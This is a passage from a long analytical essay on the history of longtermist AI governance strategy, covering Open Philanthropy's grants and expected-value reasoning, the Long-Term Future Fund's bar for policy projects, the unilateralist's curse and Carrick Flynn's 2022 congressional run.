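Most of this research measured or modelled something fairly specific. Only Hanson's book looks much like the scenario-building that Garfinkel had asked for, and Muehlhauser listed neither Dafoe's agenda nor the paper on desiderata. This somewhat supports the reviewers who had told Flynn that the field might already have enough well-defined questions. But people may have thought to ask about AI timelines and chip supply chains only because Bostrom and others had explained why they mattered.

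### Two maps of the field

Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. Clarke placed their work on a spectrum from strategy research through tactics research, policy development and advocacy to implementation. This resembles Flynn's sequence, but Clarke did not expect people to finish one stage before starting the next. Clarke argued that working on a policy would teach people how to make policy, even when nobody could be sure that the policy was robustly good, and that it would be bad to start learning this only once the important decisions were close. Clarke still urged great care with policies that might turn out to be harmful or limit later choices.

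Clarke also gave examples of how answers to strategic questions would change what the field does. If transformative AI is coming soon, it makes less sense to spend many years building a large body of experts. If it arrives in a sudden jump, only a few actors will matter, and most of the value will come from influencing them. These conclusions are useful, but they concern where people should work, not what governments should do. A commenter doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy research to implementation.

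The other map of the field was a series that began with *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (Maas 2022). Maas sorted the field into 15 perspectives. People with the "exploratory" perspective think we are too uncertain to act safely and should do research. "Anticipatory" people want laws now that are designed for future AI, and "containing" people want to delay or prevent transformative AI. Maas left the fifteenth perspective open for an approach that nobody had thought of.

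Maas distinguished strategic clarity from consensus, where nearly everyone shares one plan, and from coherence, where people pursue different plans without undermining each other's. The field might not need consensus, but coherence would take some effort. For example, people who want laws for future AI would talk openly to policymakers about AGI, while some people building networks of influence would rather avoid the subject.

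Maas preferred a portfolio of approaches but would change it if transformative AI seemed very close. One reader agreed with 10 of the 15 perspectives and thought people should more or less pursue all of them. The map showed why people disagreed but did not settle who was right. Another reader suggested that Maas list, for each perspective, the evidence that should change someone's mind about it, and Maas promised to do so. A third reader asked why the series seemed to have stopped after its second post, and Maas replied that the plan was to continue it as a long report. In 2023 the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* still found a lack of clarity about the field's different research programmes.

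### Learning from inside institutions

Progress may have been slow partly because most of these people were studying governments and companies from outside. The commenter who compared AI strategy to medicine had warned Flynn about this in 2017. By 2021 Muehlhauser was advising most people who wanted to do strategy research to work first in a key government or a leading AI company, ideally both, so that they would know in detail what such organisations can and cannot do.

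Rozendal and colleagues were at first wary of learning by engaging with policymakers, because approaching the wrong ones, or approaching them in the wrong way, could make governments take existential risk less seriously. After Max objected, they agreed that observing an institution from the inside can be very valuable and does not seem very risky. Their worry was about people who try to change an institution before they understand the strategic situation. This partly answers the case for waiting, since someone can learn how a ministry works without lobbying for anything.

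Dafoe used the history of nuclear weapons to show what each kind of knowledge is good for. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to agree on this in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, technical details and the personalities of a few officials, which nobody could have worked out decades before. Dafoe predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance was "almost guaranteed to fail", though the people who wrote it would learn a lot.

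Experience also has limits. An official who has spent ten years in a ministry may know exactly how it would respond to a new law but not know whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly. The studies Muehlhauser found most informative were mostly about questions like the second.

### The scenario test in 2025

Strategy research has kept its place in careers advice. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, presents it as the opening stage of a process that should lead from confusion to sound decisions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an attempt to go through the whole process. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, considered how possible American policies would work out under four plans for developing AGI:

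- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down, and each checks that the other is complying.
- Plan B: the US government helps to build a lead of at least a year, then spends that time on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers want.
- Plan C: companies are in charge, and the leaders are concerned enough about alignment to try to buy time for it.
- Plan D: companies race each other, and the leading one is not concerned about alignment.

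Marsh thought Plan A was by far the safest and also the least likely. A good policy would make Plan A or B more likely, or make whichever plan the world ended up with go better. The two broad priorities that met this standard were to help the US government understand what was coming and to prepare for an agreement with China.

He was fully comfortable with only a few specific measures. For the first priority, he proposed a small joint committee of Congress that would last perhaps two years and could demand evidence from AI companies. For the second, he proposed a register of where advanced AI chips are and who owns them. He also wanted a plan to refit data centres so that they could run approved AI systems but not train new ones.

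Marsh was unsure about the sign of five other proposals, including export controls. Several of them would strengthen the US position if there were no agreement. If the United States wanted a deal and China was reluctant, a stronger US position might persuade China to negotiate. But if both already wanted a deal, it might make racing more attractive to the United States and leave fewer terms that both could accept. Better security at data centres had a similar problem. It would make AI systems much harder to steal, but it could also hide dangerous progress that outsiders might have learned about through poor security.

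His recommendations are more specific than Flynn's were in 2017. Flynn told governments to avoid arms races, whereas the newer proposal for a chip register is specific enough that a legislator could start drafting a bill. Some of this progress came from research and some from events. By 2025 it was much clearer which companies, countries and chips would matter, so there were fewer scenarios to consider. Muehlhauser had expected clarity to come partly from "just seeing how things play out in the world".

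The test's results also depend on which scenarios are on the list. Someone who expects AGI to take another fifty years would use different scenarios and might not get the same two priorities. The policies that passed the test also carried risks. Marsh thought bringing more AI experts into government could lead to bad regulation or help the president concentrate power. He considered this a minor drawback and recommended hiring them anyway.

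## Open Philanthropy's grants when few goals looked clearly good

Researchers could leave open for years whether a policy would do more good than harm, but Open Philanthropy had to decide what to fund in the meantime. In December 2020, Luke Muehlhauser explained how it had chosen its AI governance grants up to then.

Muehlhauser began with a success from another field. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter, who had co-written a report for it, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar on the danger that Soviet weapons would be lost or stolen. Within weeks the senators had built support for a law that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their stockpiles, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser cited the law only to show how much technology governance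 can achieve, and he did not suggest that AI posed similar risks. One difference is that the goal in 1991, keeping warheads away from terrorists, was clearly good, so Carter could stay after the briefing and start drafting a bill with the senators' staff.

### Two goals of unknown sign

Muehlhauser gave two main examples of AI goals whose sign he did not know. One was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might make systems there safer but might also shift the leading work to countries with lower safety standards. The other was faster AI progress in general.

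Faster progress might help by speeding up economic growth. When an economy grows quickly, rival groups can make deals that leave all of them better off, so politics may become less of a fight over fixed shares. But faster progress would also give researchers and governments less time to develop, test and put in place whatever they need to manage transformative AI.

In both examples, the good and bad effects could occur at once, so evidence that one is real doesn't settle the sign. That depends on which effect is larger. For regulation, someone would have to estimate how much safer the law would make American and European systems, and how far it would set their developers back against rivals elsewhere. Muehlhauser had met this problem more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other work, such as its grants for technical alignment research, though the sign of those grants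 could be uncertain too.

### The arithmetic of a $1 million grant

He showed in a footnote how such doubt affects a grant's value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of having almost no effect. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000.

A second grant has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, but it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. It is twice as likely to do good as harm, but it is worth only half as much as the first grant.

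More generally, if the chance of harm is h, the expected value is 40 − 100h units, and each unit costs $1,000,000 / (40 − 100h).

| Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected value in units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 10% | 30 | about $33,000 |
| 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 35% | 5 | $200,000 |
| 40% | 0 | no expected benefit at any price |

The grant breaks even at a 40% chance of harm, where large benefits and large harms are equally likely. A funder that could buy benefits elsewhere at $40,000 a unit would want at least 25 units for its $1 million, so it would reject this grant once the chance of harm passed 15%. At 20%, the grant would still do more good than harm on average, but the money would do more good elsewhere.

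Open Philanthropy's traditional threshold for grants, the "100x bar", required benefits worth at least 100 times the money spent, and by 2021 Muehlhauser put the figure closer to 1,000. But the funder used a different threshold for its longtermist grants and was still working out what that should be, so outsiders could not calculate how much sign uncertainty was too much.

The funder was still willing to risk most grants achieving nothing, as long as a few achieved a great deal. It called this hits-based giving. A grant with a 1% chance of producing 4,000 units has an expected value of 40 units, the same as the first grant in Muehlhauser's example, even though it will almost certainly fail. He pointed out that this approach can tolerate more grants that fail by doing nothing than grants that fail by doing harm, and added that this was just normal cost-benefit analysis.

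His example also assumes that the possible harm is no larger than the possible benefit. If the harm were 300 units, the grant would break even at a 13% chance of harm, and at 20% its expected value would be −20 units. A funder would then need to know the size of the harm as well as its probability. In AI governance, funders could do little more than guess at either.

### Where the money went

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. He guessed that over 90% of the funding in 22 of them went to AI governance work, and he described four kinds of work that the funder tended to support.

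One kind of work Open Philanthropy funded was research on how AI might develop and which intermediate goals would help. In 2020, for example, it paid for two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher to visit GovAI. Its *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* describes an earlier gift to the law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re, who planned to hire two fellows for three years.

The funder also paid for field-building. It supported 80,000 Hours' career advice and gave scholarships to people who wanted to try a career in AI policy, as described in Good Ventures' *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support*.

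A third group of grants went to organisations that advised or trained policymakers. The largest went to CSET. The Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, ran seminars on AI for congressional staff, officials and some members of Congress. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had written *Technology Roulette*, a report for the national security community on the danger of losing control of advanced technology. He received more money to take its ideas to US officials, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*.

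The other grants supported the few goals that Muehlhauser had come to think were good. His main example was high assurance, or strong grounds for confidence that an AI system will behave safely and securely. He wanted more work on how to achieve it and wider awareness of how difficult it is. So Open Philanthropy hired WestExec, a consultancy, to produce and distribute a report on how the US Department of Defense should test and verify deep learning systems. The hope was presumably that generals who knew how little such tests can guarantee would be slower to rely on the systems. Muehlhauser had no concrete list of such goals, because his expectations about how each would affect transformative AI were still changing a great deal.

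Two of the biggest grants covered more than governance. One supported all of FHI (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*). The other began a partnership with OpenAI, then a nonprofit (Open Philanthropy 2017). The table gives the sizes of these and other grants, with Muehlhauser's guess at how much of each supported AI governance.

| Grantee and year | Purpose | Amount | Share for AI governance | Record |
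|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2019 | Advice to governments | $55,000,000 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| OpenAI, 2017 | General support and a board seat | $30,000,000 | 35–90% | Open Philanthropy |
| FHI, 2018 | Research on several global risks | $12,250,810 | Under 35% | Open Philanthropy |
| UCLA School of Law, 2017 | Research | $1,536,222 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| Scholarships, 2020 | Field-building | $593,540 | Over 90% | Good Ventures |
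| WestExec, 2020 | High assurance | $540,000 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| GovAI, 2020 | Research | $450,000 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for a New American Security, for Danzig, 2018 | Advice to governments | $400,352 | Over 90% | Good Ventures |
| Wilson Center, 2018 | Advice to governments | $400,000 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND, 2020 | High assurance | $30,751 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |
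| Andrew Lohn, 2020 | High assurance | $15,000 | Over 90% | Open Philanthropy |

CSET received most of the money from grants that went almost entirely to governance. Of the other 21 grants in that group, 17 totalled about $5.5 million, a tenth of what CSET received. Several were planning grants, which paid an institution to look for projects that might be worth funding. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $118,307 to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and $67,000 to a security centre at Stanford University to explore projects on AI accidents in the context of technology competition.

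Open Philanthropy continued in much the same way after 2020, with larger sums. It gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million more that August (Good Ventures, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*). In January 2022 it gave the Wilson Center $2 million to train congressional staff and other policymakers (Good Ventures, *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)*), and that July it gave the Center for a New American Security $5.1 million (Good Ventures, *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*).

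### The bets on CSET and OpenAI

Open Philanthropy expected calls for government action on AI to grow as the technology improved. Whether that action did good would depend on details that were hard to foresee, so the funder wanted officials to have good advice when the time came. It also agreed with Danzig that national security officials often paid too much attention to technological superiority. A country that is ahead of its rivals can still suffer an accident or end up in an arms race that nobody intended. Better-informed officials might see these dangers sooner.

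This reasoning allowed Open Philanthropy to spend $55 million on policy work without choosing which policies to support. But CSET planned to give policymakers "practical policy options", so Open Philanthropy had in effect left the choice of options to people who knew Washington better. That made sense if the main problem was ignorance of how government works, but it helped less with judging long-run effects, which CSET's staff could not observe either.

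In its written reservations about the grant, Open Philanthropy said that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, might be premature and harmful, and that CSET could bring about such regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. It also worried that nobody yet knew enough to give officials useful advice. It made the grant anyway because it trusted CSET to share its caution and communicate carefully. Its confidence that the grant would do more good than harm depended a good deal on CSET's director, Jason Matheny, and it said that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

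The OpenAI grant gave Karnofsky a seat on the company's board and, with one other member, oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote that it made the $30 million grant more for this partnership than for anything the money would buy. It considered planning ten or more years ahead very difficult, and thought a close relationship with a leading developer would help it respond to many possible situations. If transformative AI came within 20 years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

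Open Philanthropy was unsure whether distributing AI broadly, one of OpenAI's main early ideas, would reduce the risks or increase them, since developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. It considered the two organisations' different starting assumptions a reason to work together. The published case for the grant did not discuss whether it might speed up AI, although faster progress was one of Muehlhauser's two examples of a goal with an unknown sign. Some effective altruists later argued that the grant had sped up AI by encouraging talented people to work at OpenAI, while others thought that the influence on the board justified the grant.

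Personal ties made the decision harder for outsiders to judge. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

### Three bottlenecks

Since about 2015 the funder had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money on AI governance as fast as it wanted. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser blamed three bottlenecks:

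- Very few longtermists were available to work on AI governance.
- The field lacked strategic clarity.
- It was hard to define research projects that would provide such clarity and that people outside longtermism could carry out.

Each of these difficulties made the others harder to overcome. If the funder had known which goals were good, it could have paid anyone who pursued them well, whatever their reasons. It needed research to find out, but longtermists would have to do most of that research, and there were too few of them. Hiring others was difficult in a minority of cases because a project might spread dangerous information. More often, it was difficult because people approached a question differently depending on the outcomes they cared about. For example, someone who studies AI accidents to protect hospital patients will look at different systems from someone who worries about accidents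 that could end civilisation.

A commenter who had helped governments plan for the long term disputed the second bottleneck. They thought hardly anyone had seriously tried to choose intermediate goals, since they had seen no lists of plausible goals and very few scenario exercises. When they asked longtermists at several research organisations about policy research, they repeatedly heard that it was somebody else's job. They had found it fairly easy to identify good goals themselves, such as equipping the people in charge of AI policy to make good decisions in a crisis. One step towards this would be to clarify who is responsible when armed forces buy AI systems.

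Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. He wrote that there was no consensus even on making governments generally smarter about AI policy, though in some cases the objection was less that this would do harm than that it wouldn't matter much.

This reply is awkward for the CSET grant, the largest on Muehlhauser's list, because the grant's main purpose was better-informed government, and not everyone in the field agreed that this goal was good. Muehlhauser did not require consensus before spending large sums, and a funder can reasonably back its own judgement against that of its colleagues. Much of the work he mentioned was private, so outsiders could not tell whether it had failed to persuade people because the questions were too hard or because the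 work was poor.

### Preparing for a "crunch time"

Given these bottlenecks, Muehlhauser advised most longtermists to prioritise their future impact. They could spend years building credibility in government or industry and learning what they were good at, then help implement good ideas once it was clearer which ones were good. They could also help bring other thoughtful longtermists into the field. People who wanted to enter US policy could apply to a technology policy fellowship Open Philanthropy had set up.

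He wanted them to be well placed when the "AI crunch time" came. He expected many of the most important decisions to come from officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and from technology companies with very large amounts of computing power, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Semiconductor companies might also matter, such as the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. A longtermist in one of these governments or companies would be useful in many scenarios, so the advice could work without agreement on goals.

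But its success depended on timing. If crunch time began in 2025, the earliest date he thought likely, someone who took the advice in 2021 would have had four years to prepare, which is enough to get a junior post in a ministry but probably not to run a department. If it began in 2060, the same person could have a whole career behind them. Muehlhauser also acknowledged that people might make many of the most important decisions before crunch time, when their importance would be hard to recognise. Someone saving their influence for later could then miss the chance to affect those decisions.

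### Whether the alternatives were safer

Refusing a grant carries the same uncertainty as making it, with the signs reversed. Refusal can look safe because Muehlhauser's arithmetic sets zero at what would have happened without the grant. A funder that turns down the second $1 million grant has a 40% chance of missing 100 units of benefit and a 20% chance of avoiding 100 units of harm. On average it gives up 20 units, so refusing is the better choice only if the funder finds a better use for the money.

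In 2021, Muehlhauser wrote that if a grant fell short of the threshold, Open Philanthropy would rather spend the money on something better, perhaps in another field, or save it for better opportunities. So the arithmetic is a reason to choose grants carefully, but it doesn't by itself show that waiting is best.

The research, training and advice Muehlhauser preferred could also do harm. He listed work he thought had probably improved the outlook, including ideas for international cooperation on AI, analyses of the semiconductor supply chain, newsletters, career guides and the Wilson Center's seminars. He added in a footnote that each had presumably helped only a little, "typically with some remaining sign uncertainty".

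Such work could backfire. A researcher might publish something that helps a reckless developer, and a scholarship holder might go on to speed up AI development at a company. Even the assurance work could do harm if better tests made armed forces more willing to use AI in weapons. Advice to governments could attract premature attention to AI, as the funder itself feared CSET would. Yet it hoped the Wilson Center's seminars would, among other things, "raise the salience of AI policy" in Washington, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)*.

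A fair comparison would calculate the expected value of the alternatives in the same way. Suppose a $1 million field-building grant has a 30% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is 25 units, more than the 20 units of Muehlhauser's second grant. But if the chance of harm is 10%, the two grants are equal, and few people could say with confidence whether the true figure for a scholarship scheme is 5% or 10%. Muehlhauser published no such estimates for real grants, so his readers had to trust his judgement that research and field-building were the better options.

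There is still good reason to think they often did. If licensing turns out to be a mistake, a campaign for a licensing law can do little good, but a well-trained official can change their mind and oppose it. People who learn more by 2030 can therefore avoid some of the harm from a bad guess in 2020. This argument is strongest when grantees share the funder's aims and keep learning. It is weaker for a large think tank whose staff have their own aims, and weaker still for a company competing to build the technology.

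Muehlhauser's list can't show how much sign uncertainty affected the funder's choices, because it includes the grants he made but not the proposals he turned down or why he turned them down. Annual spending also depended on how much time his staff had and which opportunities they found. If hardly anyone asked for money to campaign for an AI law before 2020, the list would look much the same whether or not he worried about doing harm.

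## The Long-Term Future Fund's higher bar for policy projects

More is publicly known about the proposals that the smaller Long-Term Future Fund rejected. In August 2022, one of its past grantees compiled what he knew about these rejections and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, replied that she did hold some policy projects to a much higher standard than other work, and defended doing so.

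### The complaint

In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, weeatquince (2022) argued that the fund invited applications for policy work but rarely funded it, especially for new projects. The only published grant he had found for influencing policy was a 2019 grant to him, for an existing group in the British Parliament that advocated for future generations. The fund told him of at least one more that it had not written up.

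He also knew of five applicants whom the fund had rejected, although all of them looked competent to him. One worked at an established think tank, three were groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, and one was a group planning a mass campaign. One of the five later got money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then a major donor to effective altruist causes. Several applicants had reported puzzling feedback:

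- The fund saw high downside risks but could not say what they were.
- The fund wanted to support the project, but someone it could not name had vetoed it.
- Start-up policy projects were too risky.
- The project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the fund came to dislike it.

weeatquince called this evidence circumstantial and accepted that the rejected projects might really have been harmful. The five rejections are weak evidence by themselves. The fund accepted 34 of 211 applications in 2020, and at that rate five ordinary applicants would all fail about 42% of the time. His best evidence was that staff had told him they applied a higher bar to policy work.

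### The fund's reply

Bergal answered the same day. She distinguished research on policy, which the fund regularly supported at GovAI and elsewhere, from projects that deal directly with policymakers. Her bar for the latter was "much higher", and she could think of three such grants in the past year, two of them to new projects. She spoke only for herself, because the fund worked more as a group of separate managers than as one body. But she suspected that many of the other managers had a high bar too, and she thought her own opinion had strongly influenced past decisions.

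She confirmed much of the rest. She preferred experienced applicants but did not insist on the 20 years in the field that weeatquince had suggested funders might require. The fund was stricter with organisations than with other projects, because an organisation may carry on after the fund decides it isn't worth supporting. Sometimes people told the fund things in confidence that made a project look riskier or less useful, and the fund then rejected the project without telling the applicant what it had heard or from whom.

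Bergal listed four ways in which a project that deals with policymakers could do harm:

- It could promote a harmful policy.
- It could make an important issue partisan.
- It could leave policymakers thinking that people who care about the long-term future are unrealistic, incompetent or unpleasant to work with.
- It could "take up the space", so that later groups feel they have to work through it.

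Only the harmful policy involves sign uncertainty about goals. In the other three cases, the goal may be good and the project may still set it back. Suppose everyone agrees that AI companies should have to report serious accidents. An inexperienced group brings a senator a bill so vague that her staff waste two weeks on it. A year later a better group arrives with a good draft, and the staff won't meet them. A competent lawyer might have prevented this, but more research on AI would not have. Both kinds of harm lower a grant's expected value in the same way in Muehlhauser's arithmetic, but waiting for strategic clarity helps only when the goal itself is in doubt.

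Bergal also doubted that many of the projects would have done much good. A lot of those she had rejected were about AI, and she didn't think the field had very good concrete requests to make of policymakers. When a critic pressed her on the risks, she said she had usually reasoned that a project had little upside and some downside. So part of the higher bar came from the lack of good proposals, which Muehlhauser had also complained about, and not from fear of clumsy lobbying.

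weeatquince disagreed about the proposals. In two years of policy work he had never run short of low-risk things to ask for, such as caution in the military use of AI, or incentives for government to hire competent people who take risks seriously. But he agreed that British AI policy had very little chance of reducing the risk from AI, and he said that none of the five applicants he knew of had focused on it. He and Bergal were therefore partly talking about different projects. He guessed that AI risks were about three times as likely as those from pandemics and unknown sources, but that British policy work could reduce the other risks about six times as easily. On those figures, policy work on the other risks would be worth about twice as much.

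### Oliver Habryka's scepticism

Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, had a more basic objection. He was probably the manager most sceptical of policy work. He had interviewed weeatquince, who remembered being asked for an hour whether all policy work was a waste of time. Habryka called that description a strawman. He said he had asked how the project would overcome obstacles that many people in policy report, and that he asked people who wanted to do alignment research similar questions. But he was more confident that some alignment research would work, and he thought a weak alignment project would do less harm than a weak piece of advocacy.

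He had seen quite a few attempts to get clever people into government fail, and many of the people he interviewed found it hard to think clearly once they were there. He also thought it somewhat uncooperative for a movement to seek power by placing its members in office. These objections count against the careers that Flynn and Muehlhauser had recommended as well as against lobbying.

Habryka said that there had been no real policy successes for the long-term future. When a commenter cited the removal of lead from the air, which had protected people's intelligence and health, he agreed that it might be a great intervention. But he would have been somewhat worried about whether it sped up dangerous technologies more than it helped humanity cope with them. This doubt was about the goal itself, so running the project well would not have removed it.

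Bergal said Habryka had been the main evaluator for almost none of the policy applications, so his scepticism explains less about the rejections than it might seem to. Linch, who also worked for the fund, worried that Habryka's comments implied a higher bar than the fund's managers used.

Muehlhauser commented briefly that he broadly disagreed with the post and broadly agreed with Bergal. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, probably had some sympathy with her approach, since he ran its AI governance grants. weeatquince replied that he broadly agreed with Bergal too, because she had confirmed that the higher bar existed. But he thought she had not addressed his other question, whether the bar kept out valuable projects.

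### One optimist or one veto

Bergal relied heavily on advice from other people in policy. She argued that they had a stake in her decisions, because a badly run project could make their own work harder. The unilateralist's curse, which had already given effective altruists a reason not to act alone, is another argument for consulting them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to think it was a good idea for a rabbit plague to start.

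To illustrate their model, suppose a harmful policy project has a true value of −1. Several funders each estimate its value, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A funder approves the project if her estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than 1 in its favour. The chance of that is about 16%, so each funder is right 84% of the time. But even though all the funders mean well, the chance that five of them all reject the project is 0.84<sup>5</sup>, or about 42%, so it goes ahead 58% of the time.

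A veto has the opposite effect. If the project's true value is +1 and any one of five advisers can block it, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will. The table shows the chance of a wrong decision, either funding the harmful project or blocking the good one.

| People judging the project | Any one of them can decide alone | The majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
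| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 1% |

A funder who can't arrange a vote can raise her own bar instead. In a version of the model where projects are worth nothing on average, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two funders should require an estimated value of at least 0.54, and each of four about 1. A funder who adjusts in this way largely avoids the curse, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't apply to agents as such. This supports Bergal's high bar if other funders might back projects she rejects, as FTX did in one case. But by the same reasoning, an adviser with a veto should use it only on projects that look clearly bad.

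weeatquince suspected that funders did not allow for this. If advisers object to different things, he argued, they may between them block almost everything, and it could take a fund manager a while to notice. Habryka replied that the fund generally supported a project if one manager was excited about it, and that other managers needed strong reasons to stop it. But weeatquince had meant outside experts. Habryka then said that the fund rarely asked more than one or two, though in policy a negative opinion usually meant no grant, and that it did seem to ask more experts about policy than about other applications. With two advisers, the model gives a 29% chance of losing the good project. This is a real cost, but it could not by itself have blocked nearly every policy grant.

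All these figures are based on the assumption that people make mistakes independently. The fund's managers, their advisers and the staff of Open Philanthropy knew one another and had read the same essays, so they probably shared many errors. Shared errors make it less likely that one person with unusual views will fund or block a project, but they also make a majority less reliable than the figures in the table.

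Bostrom and colleagues raised a historical objection to their own proposal. People who acted against their peers' judgement have often done good, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this point. Bostrom and colleagues answered the objection by suggesting that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. They accepted that more deference would make matters worse in a group that already leans against acting alone. By 2022, longtermist AI governance was arguably such a group.

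### The costs of a high bar

Policy windows can close while a funder waits. weeatquince gave COVID as an example, and Flynn's experience supports this. Flynn helped write a pandemic prevention policy that became part of a White House proposal. According to *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* (VanderHart, 2022), the policy dropped out of the infrastructure bill that Congress passed in 2021, and few people showed interest in it afterwards. If Congress lost interest in a new disease within two years, a group that has to wait that long for its first grant may find that policymakers are no longer interested in its work.

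weeatquince also thought that funders overlooked how money can make a project safer, for example by paying for a good communications person. And if they set a much higher bar for acting than for thinking, the movement might come to welcome researchers and neglect everyone else. Such a culture could sustain itself. Bergal preferred applicants with experience of policy, but people get much of that experience from the kind of project she seldom funded.

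Ian David Moss, who knew the processes of at least three grantmakers reasonably well, thought effective altruist funders overrated the risk of accidental harm. He argued that a harmful policy is hard to pass because lobbyists, officials and rival groups all get a chance to object. He also thought that people who seem incompetent won't get far enough to do much damage, and that policymakers hear from so many groups that one more takes little of their attention. He wrote that grantmakers usually didn't list specific ways a policy project could go wrong and estimate the probability of each, and almost never asked who would get the policymaker's attention if the applicant didn't.

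Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to lead to harmful laws or partisanship. But she said that people who never get a law passed still get meetings and leave an impression. She had also seen other longtermists stay out of an area because someone was already working in it. She would have liked to quantify the risks of every application, but the managers had limited time, and most had other jobs.

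Moss's argument about harmful policies also weakens his case for funding a small new group, because if lobbyists and officials can stop its bad proposals, they can usually stop its good ones too. His question about who else would get the policymaker's attention is stronger, and Bergal did not answer it.

A commenter suggested that the fund had a blind spot, because its website listed four managers with computer science degrees and no policy experience. Bergal said the page was out of date. Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns, had joined as a manager.

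### Flynn's campaign as a test

Moss used Carrick Flynn's run for Congress that spring, as a Democrat in a new Oregon district, to judge whether politics would make longtermism partisan. He argued that if the funders who worried about partisanship were right, Flynn's run was one of the riskiest things the community had ever tried. The campaign emphasized pandemics more than AI, but Flynn's links with effective altruism were public. Snyder-Beattie (2022), who led Open Philanthropy's grants on pandemics but wrote in a personal capacity, urged forum readers to give the legal maximum in *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated to pandemic prevention*.

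Most of the money came from Protect Our Future, a political committee funded largely by Bankman-Fried. It spent more than $11 million supporting Flynn and, in the last days, over $800,000 attacking his main rival, Andrea Salinas (Monahan 2022, *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas*). One optimistic billionaire could fund spending on this scale without a grant committee's approval. Michigan Public (2022) cited a ranking of the race as the third most expensive Democratic House primary in the country, while The Economist, in *America's costliest House race and the ideology that made it so*, ranked it first among House primaries in that election cycle. Flynn came second of nine candidates with 13,052 votes, or 18%, against 26,101 for Salinas, according to Oregon's *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* (2022).

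Flynn's opponents hardly mentioned effective altruism. In *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, Daniel_Eth (2022) recalled attacks on the cryptocurrency money, Flynn's inexperience, his recent return to Oregon and his record of voting in only 2 of the previous 30 elections. Flynn had published work on superintelligence with Bostrom, but nobody used it against him. Daniel_Eth had given the maximum to the campaign, so he was not neutral, but Moss also concluded that the campaign had hardly politicised longtermism.

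This was a weak test of partisanship, because Flynn was running against other Democrats. Republicans would have had a reason to attack his ideas only if he had won the primary. One candidacy also can't show what effect a series of them would have. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* argues that effective altruists in Congress would have to vote on every bill and would nearly all be Democrats, since only about 3% of effective altruists identify as right-wing.

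The campaign is better evidence about another harm Bergal described, making a bad impression on people whose help the movement would need. Carol Greenough, a local Democratic organiser, wrote on the forum that the attack advertisements were clearly false and made government look corrupt. She had found fewer than ten contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, compared with over 750 for Salinas. She thought the donors would have done more for pandemic preparedness by approaching Salinas. In November the district elected Salinas, whom Flynn's richest supporter had paid to attack, by 50.1% to 47.7%, according to Ballotpedia.

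Moss had also argued that longtermism's billionaire allies would help protect its reputation with policymakers. FTX collapsed three months after he wrote this, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

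## Semiconductor export controls

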